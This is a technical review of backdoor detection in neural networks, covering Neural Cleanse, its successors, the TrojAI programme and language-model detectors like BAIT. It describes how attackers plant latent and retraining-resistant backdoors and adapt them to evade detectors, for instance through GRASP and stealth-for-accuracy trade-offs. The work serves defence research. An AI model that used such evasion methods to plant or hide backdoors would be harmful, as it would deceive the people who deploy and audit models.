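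Suppose an attacker wants to impersonate someone who isn't among the faces a teacher recognises. The attacker changes the teacher's inner layers so that any face with the trigger produces almost the same internal signals as that person's face. The teacher has no label for this person, so Neural Cleanse has no label to scan. If a company later builds a student from the teacher to recognise its own staff, including this person, the company's ordinary training on clean photographs connects those signals to the new label and activates the backdoor.

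Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. It succeeded on 96.6% of triggered images for handwritten digits and on 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. They describe the students' accuracy on clean images as comparable to that of students from a clean teacher. This is fair for three tasks, but on faces the attacked students scored 91.8% and the clean teacher's students scored 97.4%, a difference a careful user might notice.

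Neural Cleanse can scan the student, but on the face-recognition student the trigger it recovered differed markedly from the real one. The backdoor looks like one that Neural Cleanse should find, since its trigger is a square in the bottom right corner that covers 4% of the image and works on inputs of every class. Yao and colleagues suggest that a search from the input to the final label can't detect a manipulation that ends in the middle of the network.

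I don't find this convincing as it stands.

The planted square sends images to the target label in the finished student, so it is a valid solution to the search regardless of how the signal travels through the network. Neural Cleanse can also detect a backdoor when the recovered trigger looks wrong. In the original study, it flagged both Trojan models even though the recovered triggers looked nothing like the planted ones. *Regula Sub-rosa* gives no anomaly index for the student, so it shows that trigger inversion failed to reproduce the trigger, but not that the backdoor passed the outlier test.

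Of the four defences tested, only retraining more of the network worked. In the face-recognition model, the attacker had tied the backdoor to the 14th of 16 layers. When the student's training also updated any earlier layer, attack success fell to zero. The user doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so retraining all of them is safest. But people use transfer learning because they have little data, and accuracy on clean images fell as more layers were retrained on the same data.

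By November 2026 this defence was no longer reliable. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that survives retraining of the whole network. They mainly tested defences on a model pretrained on ImageNet, which the user then adapts to sort satellite and aerial images into 45 classes. The trigger sent 0.01% of images to the target class, "parking lot", in the released model, and 87% after ordinary retraining on clean images. The 2019 latent backdoor reached only about 2% on the same task, which is roughly the share of test images that actually show parking lots.

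Jin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on ten clean models, five released models and the five retrained ones. It flagged none of the clean or released models. This was expected for the released models, because their backdoor wasn't yet active and there was no shortcut to find. It flagged one of the five retrained models, in which the backdoor was active, but the real target wasn't among the five classes it listed as most suspicious for that model.

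Delayed activation can't explain the misses in the retrained models, because the backdoor was already working. The trigger is a more likely cause. It is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels, and by the earlier calculation it could need as large a total mask as a solid patch covering 6% of the image. Jin and colleagues also used their own version of Neural Cleanse, which fixes the size penalty, while the original adjusts it for each label. This may have made the mask sizes less comparable.

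The attack requires the attacker to foresee the user's task and collect similar images. In a test where the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers but the user retrained the model on handwritten digits, the trigger changed the model's answer to the target in only 0.04% of cases.

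## Successor methods, adaptive attacks and large comparative tests

Neural Cleanse misses many backdoors whose triggers are filters, warps or faint patterns. If the cause is its stamping formula, a search using a formula that can represent such triggers should find them. But a better formula won't help much if the cause is trigger inversion itself.

### Searching inside the network

Wang, Mei and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse, moved the search for triggers from pixels to the network's internal features in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022). Their method, FeatureRE, splits the classifier into a part $A$ that turns an image into internal signals and a part $B$ that turns those signals into a label. When they plotted the signals of six kinds of backdoored model, they found that most images with the trigger produced similar activity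 in a small group of neurons, however different the images were.

This helps with a photo filter, for example. A model with a filter backdoor has to recognise the filter somehow, and the signals of that recognition may be much the same for every photograph. FeatureRE searches for them by solving

$$\min_{F,m}\ \ell\big(y_t,\ B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot p)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the set of signals from a clean image, $m$ is a mask that selects neurons, $p$ is a fixed pattern of signals, and $\odot$ means multiplying value by value. The formula is the one Neural Cleanse uses for stamping, with neurons in place of pixels. The pattern $p$ must be the average signal from images altered by $F$, a second neural network that edits pictures. The edited pictures must stay close to the originals and produce similar signals at the selected neurons, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE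 flags the model if pasting in the pattern makes it assign the label to more than 80% of images.

The same group's next detector keeps the mask and pattern but also learns where to apply them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write a triggered image as

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot\Delta\big)$$

where $\phi$ converts the image into some other representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ changes nothing, this is Neural Cleanse again. UNICORN trains two networks to stand in for $\phi$ and its inverse, so that a trigger that looks different in every picture might become a fixed pattern in the new representation.

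A search this flexible can easily find a transformation that makes the model misclassify images without using the backdoor. UNICORN therefore also requires the trigger's internal signals to produce the target label when combined with the remaining signals of other randomly chosen images. Without that requirement, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65% in one network design.

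The table shows how many of 20 backdoored models each method caught. Each method also wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Photo filter | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Input-specific | not tested | 19 | not tested |

The Neural Cleanse figures come from the UNICORN paper because the FeatureRE paper doesn't test Neural Cleanse. The comparison is probably still fair, because the two papers report the same counts for two other pixel-based detectors, TABOR and K-Arm, which suggests that they used the same models. On the input-specific triggers, TABOR caught 3 of 20 and K-Arm caught 2.

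Neural Cleanse does much better on fixed patterns here than in Liu and colleagues' tests. However, the patch was only 3×3 pixels, or 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image, a size it also handled well in those tests.

Neural Cleanse therefore fails on filters and warps largely because of its pixel formula, and trigger inversion can handle such triggers with a better formula. The new methods still assume that the trigger is small, but they measure its size somewhere other than in the pixels.

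### Repairing the comparison between labels

A better trigger formula does not fix the outlier test, which can never flag a model with two labels and fails when most labels have backdoors. At ICLR 2022, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis presented a detector for both cases, which their paper's title calls "two-class and multi-attack scenarios".

FeatureRE applies the fixed 80% threshold to each pair of source and target labels instead of comparing labels with one another, so it doesn't need a majority of clean labels. In a test on all-to-all backdoors, it detected 9 of 10 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. The same rule could in principle work with two labels, but Wang, Mei and colleagues don't test that case.

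FeatureRE scans label pairs in about nine minutes per model on CIFAR-10 and two and a half hours on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. It is this fast because it uses K-Arm, which switches between labels during the search. K-Arm keeps returning to the labels that look most promising, based on how small the recovered trigger is and how fast it is shrinking. Reese and colleagues report that this cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

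They also describe a model in which the target label's trigger stayed larger than the triggers for many clean labels until the fifth round of K-Arm's search. The early ranking that Neural Cleanse uses to save time could discard the target label in such a model.

### Attackers who know the defence

In all of these results, the attackers didn't prepare for the particular detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must evade. In *TROJANZOO* (2020), Pang, Zhang and colleagues built a platform for testing many attacks and defences under the same conditions, and ran Neural Cleanse against eight attacks, with ten models for each.

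Neural Cleanse's average anomaly index was above 2 for six of the eight attacks. It was highest for the simple BadNets patch, at 3.08. The two exceptions were an attack that designs the trigger and the model together, at 1.66, and one that adds an extra module to the network, at 0.04.

The latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues scored an average of 2.12 across ten models, although the recovered trigger overlapped very little with the planted one. This supports the suspicion that the outlier test can flag a latent backdoor even when trigger inversion doesn't reproduce its trigger. Because the average is so close to the threshold, some of the models may well have passed the test.

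For the adaptive tests, Pang and colleagues chose one defence from each of four families, including ABS but not Neural Cleanse. The adapted attack did better than the ordinary one against all four. Against STRIP, which checks incoming images for triggers, the share of triggered images caught fell by more than 85 percentage points.

*TrojanZoo* used ABS to inspect a model whose attacker had prepared only for STRIP, and ABS flagged it. The paper concludes that combining complementary defences may protect against adaptive attacks. The evidence is thin, because the paper tested only one combination and the attacker had prepared for only one of its two defences. ABS also flagged all ten labels, so the defender couldn't have used it to identify the one the attacker had chosen. The abstract of the 2022 version still says that adaptive attacks can often evade individual defences, but it no longer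 mentions combining them.

The same tests raise doubts about repairing a model by retraining it. After Pang and colleagues retrained a model using the trigger that Neural Cleanse had recovered, Neural Cleanse classified it as clean. But ABS then found small triggers with success rates above 90% for all ten labels. Before the retraining, it had found one only for the target label. Retraining with the attacker's real trigger gave the same result, so the problem came from the retraining, not the recovered trigger.

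Attackers usually have to give up some model accuracy or attack success to evade a detector. An adaptive attack on FeatureRE reduced detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. But it also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might well reject such a model.

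*CLIP-Inspector* describes an attack that instead sacrifices reliability to avoid detection. The backdoor responds only to the exact trigger, not to the close imitations that a search tends to find. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but average attack success fell from 99% to 64%, and the CLIP-Inspector detector still found the backdoor in 8 of 10 models. Neural Cleanse might do worse against such a backdoor, because its search requires a trigger with 99% success and the planted trigger falls far short of that.

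Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that makes the trigger harder to find by gradient-based search, in which an optimiser improves its score in small steps. They report that GRASP evades such searches without making the backdoor less stealthy or more vulnerable to other defences. This is a problem for trigger inversion in general, since FeatureRE and UNICORN also use gradient-based search.

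### The TrojAI tests

Most of the tests so far were small, and the people who ran them usually had a method to promote. TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, was much larger, and it was harder to tune a detector for it. Research teams submitted detectors to a test server, which ran them on a hidden mixture of clean and backdoored models. By 2022 the programme had produced more than 10,000 backdoored models, according to Pang and colleagues, and the teams didn't know which attack had been used on each one. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds added text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, cybersecurity models and large language models.

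Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is faster but works best on small models for which the defender has reference examples.

Trigger inversion achieved acceptable results in more than half the rounds. The table gives the AUC for the image rounds. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

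| Round | Purdue–UMass | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

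These results come from specialised successors, so they don't show how the original Neural Cleanse would have scored. Scores also varied widely between teams. In February 2021, one team's trigger inversion was barely better than guessing, while another's reached 0.93 on the same models, so the general approach guarantees little without a good implementation.

The full list of results also makes trigger inversion look somewhat stronger than it was. It includes two perfect scores on game-playing agents, but Reese and colleagues say the method they describe for those rounds doesn't explicitly invert triggers. It measures how strongly an agent's decisions respond to small changes in its input, and feeds those measurements to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored agents.

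Computing time became a serious obstacle in object detection, where a model has to find and label several things in one picture. A search must consider many combinations of object, position and target label. Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar scanners needed 50 hours per model on average, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a detector from the Purdue–UMass team, cut this to a few hundred seconds by briefly searching all the candidates and then concentrating on the most promising ones.

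Reese and colleagues list limits that include the computation required, the difficulty with several triggers for one label, and triggers designed to look like ordinary features of the data. A search may recover a trigger of this last kind, but the defender then has trouble telling that someone planted it.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

TrojAI's organisers found that models often develop natural backdoors, for instance by associating cows with grass. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, but the supplier may not have planted it. In TrojAI's second round, natural triggers were common and caused many false alarms.

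Ex-Ray, another detector from the Purdue–UMass team, tries to distinguish natural patterns from planted ones. Suppose a search finds a pattern that makes a model classify horses as deer. Ex-Ray first identifies the internal features that distinguish real horses from real deer, by looking for the smallest set of neurons whose values it can swap between the two classes to swap their labels. It then checks which features the recovered pattern changes. If they are largely the same ones, perhaps those for antlers, it treats the pattern as natural. If the pattern changes unrelated features, somebody probably planted it. Adding this check improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

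An attacker could evade the check by building a trigger from the target's real features, which Ex-Ray might then classify as natural. The check also only determines whether an attacker planted the weakness. If an antler-shaped pattern can fool the model, that is a concern for anyone deciding whether to use it in a car, whether or not the weakness was planted.

### Language models and newer vision models

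Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about detecting backdoors in large language models. They call the situation a "security crisis" because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. In their view, this makes traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024. The Purdue–UMass detector, BAIT, did so by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every possible first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. A backdoor that changes the model's general behaviour may have no such sentence to find, so the perfect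 score doesn't contradict pessimism about detecting backdoors in general.

*CLIP-Inspector* tests detectors on a newer kind of vision model, versions of CLIP that a supplier has adapted by prompt tuning. This method leaves the main image and text networks unchanged and trains only a small extra network. The test set has one clean and four backdoored models for each of ten datasets. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. It identified the target label in 4 of the 40 backdoored models and flagged 140 clean labels across all 50 models.

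The success rates of the patterns Neural Cleanse recovered didn't separate clean models from backdoored ones, but the patterns' sizes helped somewhat. On one dataset, the recovered pattern for the target label had a size of 575 to 4,896 in four backdoored models and 9,875 in the clean one. However, a defender has no clean copy for comparison, and the outlier test, which compares labels within a single model, caught only one of the four backdoors.

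The CLIP-Inspector detector limits every pattern to the same faint change, at most 4 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, and compares how well the patterns succeed and how easily the search finds them. Neural Cleanse instead compares the sizes of patterns that all succeed. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly.

That limit suits the test because the main attack used the same limit. None of the four attacks used an ordinary patch, so the result provides little evidence about how Neural Cleanse would handle a sticker trigger in a CLIP model.

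Neural Cleanse is still a standard test for new attacks in 2026. Yang and colleagues used it for Checkerboard, and Jin and colleagues used it for *Poison-then-Hide*. An attack passes when no label's recovered pattern is unusually small with the settings used. Passing is weak evidence of stealth for a trigger spread over the whole image, because Neural Cleanse missed 18 of 20 ordinary photo filters in UNICORN's tests. It would be stronger evidence if the same paper showed that its copy of Neural Cleanse catches a small patch in the same kind of model, and that the new attack also evades a detector designed for whole-image triggers.
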